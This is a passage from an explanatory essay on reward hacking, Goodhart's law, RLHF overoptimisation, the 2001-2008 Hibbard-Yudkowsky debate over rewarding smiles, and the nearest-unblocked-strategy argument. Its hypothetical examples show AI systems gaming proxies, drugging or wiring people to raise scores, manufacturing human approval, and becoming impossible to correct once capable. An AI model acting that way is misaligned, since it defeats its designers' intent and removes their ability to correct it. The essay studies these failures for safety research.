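# Why Adding Reward Terms to a Flawed Objective Tends to Fail

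## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Designers of AI systems can rarely write down everything they want, so they give a system something measurable to maximise, such as points in a game or approving ratings from people. A system that is good at maximising the measure sometimes does so in ways nobody wanted. The easiest repair is to keep the measure and add a term to it, such as a penalty for the bad behaviour or a bonus for human approval. Many AI safety researchers think such repairs tend not to last, because a system that searches hard enough will find another way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The debate is more than twenty years old. An early round, from 2001 to 2008, concerned a proposal to reward machines for human smiles, and researchers can now also draw on theorems, experiments and commercial products.

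### A robot that earns points for dirt

The designers of a cleaning robot want a clean house, an intact carpet, a healthy cat and many other things they would think of only after something went wrong. The *true objective* is everything the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down. They can measure the weight of dirt in the robot's bin, so they award one point per gram. This weight is the *proxy objective*, or proxy, the measurable stand-in that the robot is meant to optimise. The *reward function* is the rule that turns behaviour into points. An *optimiser* is any process that searches for options that score high on an objective. Here it is the algorithm that trains the robot, though a planning program inside the robot would also count.

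Some invented numbers help. In an hour of ordinary vacuuming the robot picks up 40 grams. Suppose the search then turns up another routine: empty the bin onto the floor, vacuum up the heap, repeat. That brings in 600 grams an hour. The score has risen fifteenfold and the house is no cleaner, which makes this a case of *reward hacking*, scoring high on the proxy in ways that fail the true objective. The designers notice, and they subtract two points for every gram that leaves the bin. Dumping now earns 600 − 1,200 = −600 points, and training will drop it. Their new term is a *patch*: a reward or penalty term that designers add to a proxy to remove an observed fault while the rest of the proxy stays. (If they had thrown out the bin sensor and paid for the state of the floor at the end of the day, that would have been a new proxy, which is a different repair with troubles of its own.)

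The patch lowers only the score for dumping, so the routine that scored next highest is now the best. In a house without potted plants, that may be ordinary vacuuming, in which case the patch has worked. But if there are potted plants, the robot can knock one over and collect 300 grams of soil. The penalty does not apply because the soil was never in the bin. Writers on AI safety call this the *nearest unblocked strategy*, the option most like a forbidden one that the prohibition does not cover.

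It also depends on how far the search goes. A robot that explores little might vacuum for years without touching a pot. *Optimisation pressure* is how far the search has moved from ordinary behaviour towards the options that score highest on the proxy.

### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. At each step the system observes its situation, acts, and receives a number from the reward function. Its *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that sets the probability of each action in each situation. After a batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high total reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats. The total doesn't record why the designers included each term. It also combines rewards and penalties, so a large enough gain on one term outweighs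 a loss on another. If the designers had subtracted half a point per spilled gram instead of two, dumping would still have earned 300 points an hour, compared with 40 for doing the task as intended.

A task such as answering questions well has no equivalent of the bin sensor, so *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) derives a reward from human judgements. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person marks the better one. From many comparisons, a second network, the *reward model*, learns to score answers, usually so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person will choose. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88 percent of the time. The reward model then supplies the reward while the language model trains. The language model is therefore optimising a stand-in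 for the raters' verdicts, which are themselves a stand-in for accuracy and usefulness. Raters may like an answer because it agrees with them, and training on such verdicts can produce *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

If training goes on long enough, the proxy score can keep rising while the true objective falls, a stage that researchers call *overoptimisation*. To delay this, developers commonly subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward, which grows as the system's behaviour moves statistically further from a *reference policy*. The reference policy is a known and acceptable way of behaving, typically that of the language model before this round of training. The KL penalty is itself an added term, and a very widely used one, so anyone who claims that added terms do not work has to address it. It differs from the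 spill penalty in that it penalises distance from the reference policy rather than any particular misdeed.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person blog post that is evidently his own account, describes how central banks began in the early 1970s to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. Some of that was to be expected after an oil shock and a property crash, but the breakdowns were remarkable because they seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

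At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. He did not intend it as a law, and his own account describes it as a humorous aside based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said this one line had made him better known than perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

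Goodhart wrote "tend to", but later wordings of his claim dropped the qualifier. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the version most people now quote, in a paper on audit in British universities that its publisher later put online as *‘Improving ratings’* (2009): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The lost qualifier matters a good deal for the question of patches, because saying that measures tend to collapse leaves room for some that hold up, and for asking which ones.

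Goodhart mostly blames incentives. People who know the target adjust their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities who set it have their own reasons to report success. A statistical effect may also have contributed. If a bank picks the measure with the best record out of several, part of that record will be due to luck, so the measure will tend to perform worse afterwards.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

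*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes such mechanisms. In its basic set-up, every state of the world has a true value G and a proxy value M. A regulator who cannot act on G directly allows only the states where M is above some threshold. Raising that threshold is the simplest form of optimisation pressure.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone and gets tall players, some of whom cannot play. In the simplest model, the measure M equals the goal G plus random error, so a very high M usually reflects both a high G and a lucky error. If goal and error both follow bell curves of the same width centred on zero, an option that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5, and one that scores 20 has an expected true value of 10. The shortfall grows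 with the score, but the higher-scoring option is still the better choice. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that it is not Goodhart's law at all, which seems fair for the bell-curve case, where the expected true value never falls as the score rises.

This depends heavily on the bell curve, though. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error and derives only a very weak form of the law when the errors are normally distributed. If huge errors are much more common than that (if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. More selection then does harm, whereas with normally distributed errors it only yields less of the goal than the score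 indicates.

*Extremal* failure happens when selection reaches values where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design range, so its readings stop tracking the damage. A straight-line formula can fail in the same way, because it fits well over a short range but the terms it omits dominate further out. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the system behaves well on typical cases and then changes sharply as the optimisation gets stronger.

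*Causal* failure occurs when an action changes the measure without changing what it measures. A teacher who alters grades raises the average without improving what students have learned. The dumping robot is another example, since weight in the bin had tracked cleaning only as long as the dirt came off the floor in the first place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a counterpart in RLHF. Suppose informative answers also happen to be longer. The reward model may then learn to use length as a sign of quality, and selecting for its score will produce longer answers that are no better.

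*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant retell while cautioning that it may not have happened, British officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and local people bred cobras to collect it. Evidence about this type from machine learning came late. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes it as a type its experiments were unlikely to capture, because the models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warns that the trends it measured might not hold for models that could.

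In the formal model behind the cobra story, a regulator attaches an incentive to an agent's existing goal, so the agent's new goal is the old one plus the regulator's metric. A patch also adds a term to an existing goal, and the taxonomy treats this kind of addition as a source of trouble. The parallel is loose, since a cobra breeder arrives with interests of his own and the cleaning robot has only those that training gave it. Manheim and Garrabrant come closer to the case of patches in a footnote, where they remark that using several metrics and restrictions follows "similar dynamics" to using one. If so, every patch is one more imperfect measure, subject to the same four mechanisms. But they don't argue for the remark, and it isn't obvious. A second measure can expose the first one's errors if its own errors are unrelated to them, which is why people check a surprising reading on another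 instrument.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that patching a flawed objective does not work may be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in what it would take to prove them.

The weak version is that a patch *can* fail. The flowerpot shows how, and one documented case establishes it.

The middle version is that patches *tend* to fail as optimisation pressure grows. A list of failures is not enough to support this, because nobody collects the patches that held. The evidence has to follow patches as the pressure rises and cover a fair range of them, including sensible ones. The kind of failure also matters, because a patched proxy that drives the true objective down is more dangerous than one that only stops yielding improvements. The analysis of thick-tailed errors suggests that objectives that look very similar can fail in either way.

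The strong version of the claim, that *no series* of patches can succeed, is literally false. If M is the proxy and G is the true objective, adding the term G − M to M gives G. But the robot's designers cannot write that term, since it would contain everything they failed to write down in the first place. The version worth arguing about therefore concerns the patches designers can actually produce when they know only the faults they have seen. Anyone defending it has to explain why the unseen faults never run out, or why the search always reaches them.

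The evidence that follows has to be judged against each of these three versions separately, and different kinds of evidence show different things. An argument can supply a mechanism that explains why failure would happen, but not how common it is. A theorem shows that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, so the dispute moves to whether real systems meet them. An experiment measures what happens with and without the patch, usually in a setting that the experimenters have made small enough to know the true objective. Deployed systems involve real users and full-sized models, but their makers tend to change several things at once and seldom publish a comparison that isolates the added term.

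## The dispute over rewarding smiles and approval, 2001 to 2008

The dispute over smiles concerned a single proposal, which its author amended several times as critics attacked it. Much of the dispute took place by email, and he put the emails online, where anyone can still read each amendment and the reply to it.

Bill Hibbard, who worked on computer visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column in the journal *Computer Graphics*. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He thought such rules were unavoidably ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He preferred to shape motives, which in a learning machine come from reward. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness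 in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the resulting recogniser into a far more intelligent machine, which would gain reward when people were happy and lose it when they were unhappy. The true objective was for people to be happy and prosper, and the recogniser's output was the proxy.

The column already contained some repairs. Hibbard warned against reducing the machine's values to one number, such as average happiness, because the machine might then cause the deaths of unhappy people. If one person scores 8 out of 10 and another scores 2, the average is 5, and it rises to 8 when the second person dies. He suggested a mother's love as the model, since a mother values each child and gives her energy where a child needs it. He also saw that a machine that sought human company might impose itself on people who would rather be alone, and proposed to reward it only when people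 wanted its company. Because he looked for loopholes in his own scheme from the start, his later amendments are a fairer test of patching than a careless designer's would be.

### Mannequins and chirping speakers

In May 2003 Hibbard published *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small organisation that studied how to make superhuman machines safe. Hibbard's main complaint was political. The institute's guidelines left programmers to define words such as "good" and "mistaken", and he expected companies and governments to define them in their own interest, so he wanted public regulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, challenged him to name one regulation specific enough to enforce. Hibbard offered a draft in the email *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). Any learning machine above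 a certain speed, perhaps 10^15 operations a second, would have to start with human happiness as its only source of reward. Experts on human behaviour would train the algorithm that recognised happiness.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that a euphoria drug would satisfy this rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the machine would seem to work as long as it could not physically replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the ensuing fight. This point matters as much as the mannequin example, because it means that testing would not reveal the fault. A weak machine's easiest way to get happy faces is to please the people around it.

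Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that this machine would not be intelligent. He argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world and uses it to trace the long-run effects of its actions. Such a model would connect human happiness with family life, food, shelter, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. As an example, he said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice is a simple reward to him, yet it never occurs to him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any values tied to something observable.

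He was right about the last point, and it is hard to see why Yudkowsky would have minded. The example of his wife is weaker than it looks. Hibbard cares about his wife as well as her voice, and a designer who rewards a machine for the voice has supplied only part of what keeps Hibbard away from the tape recorder. His best answer is that his fuller attachment itself grew out of simple rewards, as he thought a baby's love for its mother grows out of warmth and milk. (Alex Turner later questioned from another direction whether training by reward produces systems that pursue reward.)

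Hibbard next amended his proposal in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004). He now thought a fixed recogniser was unsafe because the world would change, especially once intelligent machines began changing it. He therefore divided the machine into two groups of learning processes. One group would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the humans it currently recognised agreed with its judgements. The other group would act in the world and be rewarded for happiness as the first group defined it. This is close to the structure of RLHF, with the recognising group as the reward model, and to what companies do when they train on users' thumbs-up ratings.

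Yudkowsky (2006) replied on 12 June in the email thread *Re: Two draft papers*, replacing the mannequins with tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" The added layer depends on human agreement, which is also a signal that a powerful enough machine could manufacture. Two years later, the blog post *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gave a stranger version. In it, the machine fills space with things that it puts in the same category as programmers saying that hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make, are happiness.

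Both versions skip a step. In Hibbard's design, agreement trains only the recogniser, and the processes that act in the world get no direct reward from it. Those processes would have a reason to use the speakers only if they could predict that the speakers' approval would teach the recogniser to accept something easy to obtain, such as hydrogen, as happiness. A strong planner with a model of its own workings could predict this, but a weaker one might never discover it. Hibbard's wording does allow the speakers to count as judges, though, because the judges are whichever beings the recogniser currently takes for human, and if it ever mistook the speakers for people, their approval would confirm the mistake.

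### Telling things apart and sorting them

The email thread had begun a week earlier, after Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes. In it he quoted the 2001 column and asked whether a superintelligence built that way would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, objected that the draft lumped his idea together with a failed Army experiment, ignored his 2004 paper, and assumed an absurdly poor recogniser. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will also be able to build recognisers more accurate than people, and a molecular smiley would not fool them. In his summary of the affair, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it imagines a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

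The Army experiment is a well-known story that may be untrue. Yudkowsky, who retold it in *Magical Categories*, had never managed to trace it to a source. In the story, researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly, but it does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own pictures. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the forest pictures on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

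Yudkowsky used the tanks to answer the charge of contradiction. He argued that Hibbard was confusing two tasks, *discriminating* and *classifying*. Any computer can discriminate between two pictures by comparing their pixels, because it only has to establish that they differ. To classify pictures into those that count and those that don't, it needs a rule about which differences matter, and the pictures don't contain that rule. Someone who wanted a weather detector could have supplied the same 100 photographs with the same labels, and would have been just as dismayed by a network that learned to find tanks.

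In his worked example, the designers train the machine on three smiles labeled positive and twelve other things labeled negative: six dogs, three cats, two boats and a car. The machine then becomes superintelligent and meets eighteen new, unlabeled things. Two are smiles, three are molecular smileys, and the rest are dogs, cats, boats, galaxies and nanofactories. At least two rules fit all the labels the designers gave it.

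| Rule the machine may have learned | Training examples it sorts correctly | New things it counts as smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Only smiling people count | 15 of 15 | 2 smiles |
| Anything shaped like a smile counts | 15 of 15 | 2 smiles and 3 molecular smileys |

A system would not discover that the people-only rule is the right one just by becoming superintelligent. It would learn that smileys have no nervous systems and that its designers would be appalled to find the galaxy full of them, but these facts are true whichever rule governs its reward. A clever system will notice a false belief about the world because such a belief tends to run into contrary evidence sooner or later. The shape rule, however, makes no false predictions. It differs from the people-only rule only in the labels it gives to smileys, and the new data have no labels. The same would hold, as Yudkowsky put it, for a network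 the size of a planet.

The designers could supply the missing label by showing the machine a smiley and marking it negative. In his first reply in the thread, on 6 June, Yudkowsky argued that this correction would come too late. While the machine is weak, it cannot fill space with smileys, so nobody thinks to correct it for that. Once it can, the frowns of a few billion people count for little against a vast number of smileys. He also objected to the idea that the machine would read its own program and hand it back if it found a mistake. "The AI *is* the code", he wrote, so there is no separate mind to ask what the programmers intended.

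*Magical Categories* counts the rules a learner could choose from. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A rule marks each picture positive or negative, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each labelled picture eliminates half the remaining rules, so a million labels subtract only a million from the exponent, 2^65,536. The learner's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the labels equally well, therefore determines which rule it picks.

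The large number of possible rules proves less than it seems to. Nearly all of them are patternless noise that no practical learner would settle on, and the count doesn't show which rules a given learner prefers. Yudkowsky himself wrote that the choice depends on how the machine performs induction. His argument establishes that a recogniser, patched or not, *can* be perfect in training and wrong afterwards, and it explains why more intelligence need not help. One can only find out how often real learners choose badly by building them.

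In his last letter, of 15 June 2006, Hibbard accepted the word "classify" and tried to answer the argument on its own terms. He argued that people broadly agree about what counts as a human being, or they would not understand one another. If a machine's recogniser is rewarded for agreeing with people, a sufficiently intelligent one will learn to sort things as people do, at least where people agree, and they agree unanimously that a molecular smiley is not human. He also pointed out that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, which many algorithms might solve, so the failings of one sort of neural network don't settle the matter.

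This is a good answer to the two datasets. If people keep supplying labels while the machine learns, the set of examples no longer stops at fifteen, and the shape rule will fail the first time anyone asks about a smiley. It doesn't solve the problem with the speakers, since a machine that earns reward through agreement can gain by changing who agrees, or why. *Magical Categories* goes on to describe another case that it doesn't solve. Even if the recogniser classified every human facial expression exactly as Hibbard would, the machine could still wire real human faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. More examples of smiles can correct the recogniser's mistake about smileys, but they can't help with the wired faces, which it classifies correctly even though their smiles no longer indicate happiness.

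### Six conditions and an electrode

Hibbard felt that his critic was attacking the weakest form of his idea. In a letter of 7 June 2006, he asked the critic to attack a strong form instead and listed six conditions it would meet. The conditions were a series of repairs by someone who believed in the underlying objective. Hibbard gave some of his reasons for them in the letter and others in the 2004 paper.

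| Condition | Fault it was to remove |
|---|---|
| 1. The machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning how as people change | Smileys pass for people, or a fixed recogniser goes out of date |
| 2. People count after death, at the unhappiest possible value | Killing unhappy people raises the score |
| 3. The machine combines everyone's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives no reward for changing the number of people | Creating or removing people raises the score |
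| 4. Unhappiness weighs more than happiness | The machine serves people who are already happy |
| 5. The machine models what produces long-term happiness in each person | Immediate pleasure wins out over lasting happiness |
| 6. The machine models how people's interactions affect their happiness | None stated; presumably, helping one person at another's expense |

Only condition 2 simply adds a penalty. Conditions 3 and 4 change how the machine adds up its scores, and 5 and 6 require it to predict better. Condition 1 requires what is in dispute, which may be why Yudkowsky's only specific comment was to reword it. He wrote that "recognise" makes the answer sound like a feature of the data, and that it would be better to require the machine to classify as humans do. Anyone who grants that condition has ruled out the smiley example by assumption.

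Conditions 2 and 3 show how such repairs depend on each other. Given two people who score 8 and 2, a machine that added up everyone's happiness could create a hundred more who score 1 and raise the total from 10 to 110. Condition 3 stops that by using the average, which would fall from 5 to about 1.1. But averaging also brings back the danger Hibbard saw in 2001, that the death of the unhappy person would raise the average to 8. Condition 2 removes this incentive by counting the dead person as 0, so the average drops to 4 instead.

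Condition 2 creates new problems, however. Suppose a dying patient in great pain scores 1 and wants to be allowed to die. The average is higher with the patient alive than dead, so the machine has a reason to refuse. It can also have a reason to prevent births. Suppose a third person is born who scores 8 for a lifetime and then dies, while the other two live on. The average rises from 5 to 6 and then settles at about 3.3. A machine that gives heavy weight to the distant future would do better to prevent that birth, although condition 3 was supposed to remove any such interest in the size of the population. These problems depend on invented numbers and on one reading of a short list, and Hibbard could no doubt have added a seventh condition, but they come directly from the term that fixed the earlier problem.

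Yudkowsky did not attempt this kind of criticism. He dismissed the six conditions as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and irrelevant to his point, although Hibbard had asked for a demonstration against his strongest version and had some right to one. Another subscriber to the mailing list, Robin Lee Powell, did address the conditions, in an exchange that survives in Hibbard's letter of 8 June 2006. Powell thought they obviously failed, because a machine could locate the pleasure centres of the human brain and leave them switched on.

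Hibbard's answer came from a paper he had put online in 2005. Psychologists distinguish pleasure from a fuller kind of well-being, he argued, and the machine should go by people's expressions of long-term life satisfaction. Powell replied that permanent stimulation *is* long-term satisfaction, and that if it wasn't, the machine could stimulate the "satisfaction centers" or whatever else was needed. Hibbard answered that nobody looking at a person in that state would recognise a satisfied life. People recognise one in others who are active, who love someone, and who have meaningful work and good conversation, and he expected the machine to recognise it the same way. Since Powell could see that people wouldn't want the electrodes, Hibbard argued, a machine with an equally good model of people would have no reason to install them.

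Powell replied that he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine would care only about what makes them happy. He added, "It doesn't matter how you patch it, it's not enough." This is the boldest statement of the claim about patches in the exchange, and Powell supported it with little beyond the one example. Hibbard responded that people express their emotions partly through what they say and their whole way of living, so the machine would take these into account. He admitted that it might also need other motives.

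Powell was plainly right on one point, that giving the future more weight does not rule out a pleasure that never ends. The 2004 paper had relied on that weighting to rule out pleasures that end badly. In the usual formula, a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its value, where γ is a number below 1. A constant reward of r at every step is then worth r/(1 − γ) in total. Suppose an electrode yields 10 a step and a good ordinary life yields 7. With γ at 0.9, the electrode is worth 100 and the good life 70. With γ at 0.999, which gives the future more weight, they are worth 10,000 and 7,000, so the electrode's lead grows from 30 to 3,000.

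The recogniser does rule out the electrode, provided that it would give a low score to a person lying motionless in bliss. Each time Powell described a new way to cheat, Hibbard added to what the recogniser had to assess: satisfaction as well as pleasure, then activity, love and work, then what people say and how they live. By the end it had to cover nearly everything people care about. A reward based on such a recogniser might well be safe. But the difficulty then lies in building the recogniser rather than in listing conditions, and building it amounts to writing down the true objective, or having a machine learn it.

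Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who edited the book for which Yudkowsky was writing, later condensed this kind of exchange into a series of instructions in *Superintelligence* (2014). People tell a machine to make them smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. They tell it to make them smile without directly interfering with those muscles, and it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. They then ask it to make them happy, and it implants electrodes in their pleasure centres. The second instruction is a patch, because it still asks for smiles and only adds a ban on touching the muscles. The third replaces smiles with a new proxy, happiness, which leads to Powell's electrode. The series is weak evidence, because Bostrom chose both the instructions and the worst reading of each, and he stopped after three. He did answer the objection that the machine would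 surely know better, arguing that it may understand what people meant but that its goal is to make them happy, not to do what they meant.

### Knowing what people mean and being rewarded for it

*Magical Categories* brought the dispute to a wider audience in August 2008. In it, Yudkowsky called a mismatch between training cases and real ones "unpatchable", though not unsolvable, and said that the deep ways to address it were outside the scope of the post. The boundaries of a concept such as happiness depend on everything else its users value, and those users may have to decide whether a new kind of case falls within them. For example, the ancient Greeks could have labelled any number of people as living or dead without producing one example that would help decide whether to switch off life support.

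Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, took a middle position in the comments on the post. He agreed that rewarding happy faces was a bad idea, because the goal was too shallow to capture the intention behind it. But he thought that intelligence requires the ability to form reliable, deep abstractions. In his view, a superintelligent machine could turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it failed to distinguish smiling faces from happy people. Another commenter accepted Yudkowsky's general point but thought the smileys were among the worst examples he could have chosen. The commenter considered a drug in the water supply that left everyone deeply content a better example, and it does not require the machine to make a mistake about faces.

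Yudkowsky answered Legg that no single abstraction is the deep one. For example, an apple can be classed as a red thing, a product of evolution or an item of trade. A superintelligence will know that the smile of someone with a badly burned face is an unusual case, but it can't work out from this whether to count the smile. He also argued that Legg's point supports the opposite conclusion, because a machine that clearly distinguishes smiling faces from happiness, and is rewarded for smiling faces, will keep pursuing smiling faces.

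By this stage, the dispute involved two separate questions that the letters of 2006 had confused: whether the system knows what people mean, and whether its reward refers to what they mean. When Hibbard alleged a contradiction, he assumed that a yes to the first implies a yes to the second, but it need not. In his 2001 design, engineers finish the recogniser and wire it in before the machine becomes superintelligent. Whatever the machine then learns about human wishes changes its model of the world but not the recogniser, so it can know exactly what a smiley is and still collect reward for making one.

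A later essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, revives Hibbard's complaint in a more general form. It argues that the machines in such stories are too incoherent to take seriously, and that a real one would probably notice the incoherence and modify itself to be more stable and safer. This seems to merge the two questions again. A mismatch between the designers' intentions and the reward they wrote is a conflict between people and a machine, whose own workings may be consistent.

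Hibbard's 2004 design avoids more of the criticism than his opponents allowed. Its recogniser keeps learning, so the reward can reflect a growing understanding of people, and Yudkowsky was too quick to say that he saw no relevant difference from the 2001 version. However, the change makes the outcome depend on whether people's judgements are honest. Yudkowsky raised this in the 2008 comments, pointing out that a machine built to pursue whatever wins human approval would have no reason to distinguish good conduct from bribery and deception. In his letter of 15 June, Hibbard called his newer ideas only "more likely" to succeed, and added that he would step in if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 column.

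Since then, neural networks have learned many human concepts from examples, and some readers conclude that Hibbard had the stronger argument. They can point to a passage in *Magical Categories* that mocks the idea of training a network to play chess by showing it winning and losing sequences of moves. Networks trained on records of games now play good chess. In Go, a network from DeepMind's AlphaGo won 85 percent of its games against a strong conventional program without looking ahead, although it had also practised against itself. One critic asked a language model about the molecular smiley and reported that it answered correctly.

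Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never doubted a machine could know such things, only that it would care about them. The post supports them in part, since in the example of the wired faces recognition is perfect and the outcome is still bad. But the post also describes the real problem as "one of communication", because no set of training examples can fully mark out the boundaries of a concept like "good". He was too pessimistic about what examples can convey, and the success of modern networks counts against him. That success makes a better recogniser available before the machine that will optimise against it becomes dangerous, which Hibbard's plan required. The language model's answer about smileys is weaker evidence than it seems, because a system trained to give answers that people rate highly would give the same one even if its training had made it pursue nothing beyond the ratings.

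Human faces have become the favourite test case. Katja Grace used them as an analogy for human values in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which collects weaknesses in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival. Networks learn from examples what faces look like in fine detail, and they generate convincing ones. Critics of the analogy answer that a generator produces *typical* faces, whereas an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest as a face, which may look nothing like a typical one. Hibbard's machine would be an optimiser, searching through everything it could build for whatever its recogniser scored highest. A recogniser can be right about every face that anyone has photographed and still give its top score to something that isn't a face.

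## Why blocking one bad strategy leads to a similar one

Powell told Hibbard that no patch would be enough, but he had only one example. Yudkowsky later turned the idea into a general argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas. In round i of the argument, a machine searches for plans that score well on its objective U_i. The highest-scoring plan within its reach is X_i, which its designers dislike. They write a penalty P_i to exclude the bad part of X_i and add it to the objective, so that U_(i+1) = U_i + P_i, where P_i is negative for the plans it covers and zero elsewhere. The best plan is now acceptable, and the patch seems to have worked. Then the machine becomes more capable and can reach new plans. The best of these, X_(i+1), closely resembles X_i but differs just enough to escape P_i, so the designers have to write P_(i+1).

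In Yudkowsky's illustration, a machine's objective is human happiness. It begins by organising files, telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage, so the programmers give it more computing power. It then plans to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 units for that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise a whole list of drugs, and it plans research into a drug that isn't on the list. Once they have penalised every psychoactive drug, it plans to build a separate device to administer the heroin, then to pay people to administer it, then to run advertisements so that people take it willingly. The programmers subtract another 100 units for the advertisements, and the machine goes back to helping with the garbage. When it next becomes more capable, nobody can edit its objective against its will any more, and it finds a way to make human brains produce their own opiates.

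The programmers in the story work under favorable conditions. They see every plan before the machine carries it out, and the machine lets them change its objective until the last step. Yudkowsky concedes that people might survive such a series if the machine kept checking new plans with them indefinitely, but he wouldn't want to rely on that.

### How many penalties it takes

Some invented numbers show what keeps the series going, with the proxy score in units of happiness.

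| Plan | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Inject people with heroin | 90 | −80 |
| Inject people with cocaine | 85 | −75 |
| Pay nurses to inject people with heroin | 80 | −80 |
| Open a clinic that prescribes antidepressants | 55 | 50 |
| Do people's chores and tell them jokes | 40 | 40 |

The machine starts with heroin. A penalty of 100 for injecting it lowers that plan's score to −10, so the machine switches to cocaine. A penalty for cocaine lowers that plan's score to −15, and the machine starts paying nurses, which is slightly worse for people than the cocaine was. A third penalty leads it to choose the clinic. In general, if k bad plans outscore the best good one and each penalty covers only one plan, the designers need k penalties, and the machine keeps choosing bad plans until the last one is in place. Bad plans that score below the clinic's 55 need no penalty.

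Suppose the machine becomes more capable and finds two more plans: advertising heroin, which scores 75, and altering brains to make their own opiates, which scores 95. Both beat the clinic, so the count restarts at two. This wouldn't happen if the machine had also found a good plan that scored 100. The argument therefore holds only if new bad plans reach the top of the ranking more often than new good ones do, and the algebra of U_i and P_i doesn't establish that.

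Unlike an outright ban, a penalty can also stop working when the machine becomes more capable. If the machine learned to get 160 units out of heroin instead of 90, it would still have 60 left after the penalty of 100, which is more than it would get from the clinic.

One broad penalty can replace several narrow ones. If the designers subtract 100 for any plan that leads to someone taking a drug, all three bad plans in the table fall below zero. The clinic also falls, to −45, which leaves the chores as the best remaining plan, so people get 40 units of true value instead of 50. The broad penalty also covers the advertisements, even if nobody has thought of them yet, but it doesn't cover the altered brains, because nobody takes a drug in that plan.

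A broad penalty ends the series for good only if it covers every bad plan, known or unknown, that would outscore the best acceptable plan it leaves open. Designers can sometimes achieve this by penalising a detectable step that all the bad plans require. For example, a large enough penalty for leaving the house stops a cleaning robot from doing anything harmful in the street, without the designers having to list the possible harms.

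Yudkowsky prefers to have the machine choose only among kinds of plan that people have approved. If they have approved clinics and chores, it never considers plans involving advertisements or altered brains, and people don't have to block new bad strategies as it becomes more capable. However, this also excludes good new kinds of plan until someone approves them. The approved kinds need careful descriptions too, because there are bad ways to run a clinic.

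### Tic-tac-toe, chess and the real world

Arbital's page lists three preconditions for the argument, and simple games show what happens when one of them fails.

Blocking a bad strategy leads to a similar one only if the machine is searching for something, such as plans that produce a certain result. In that case, whatever made the blocked strategy rank highly in the search will probably make a similar one rank highly too. A program that works through a fixed list of instructions isn't searching, so if its programmers delete the line about heroin, it goes on to the next line.

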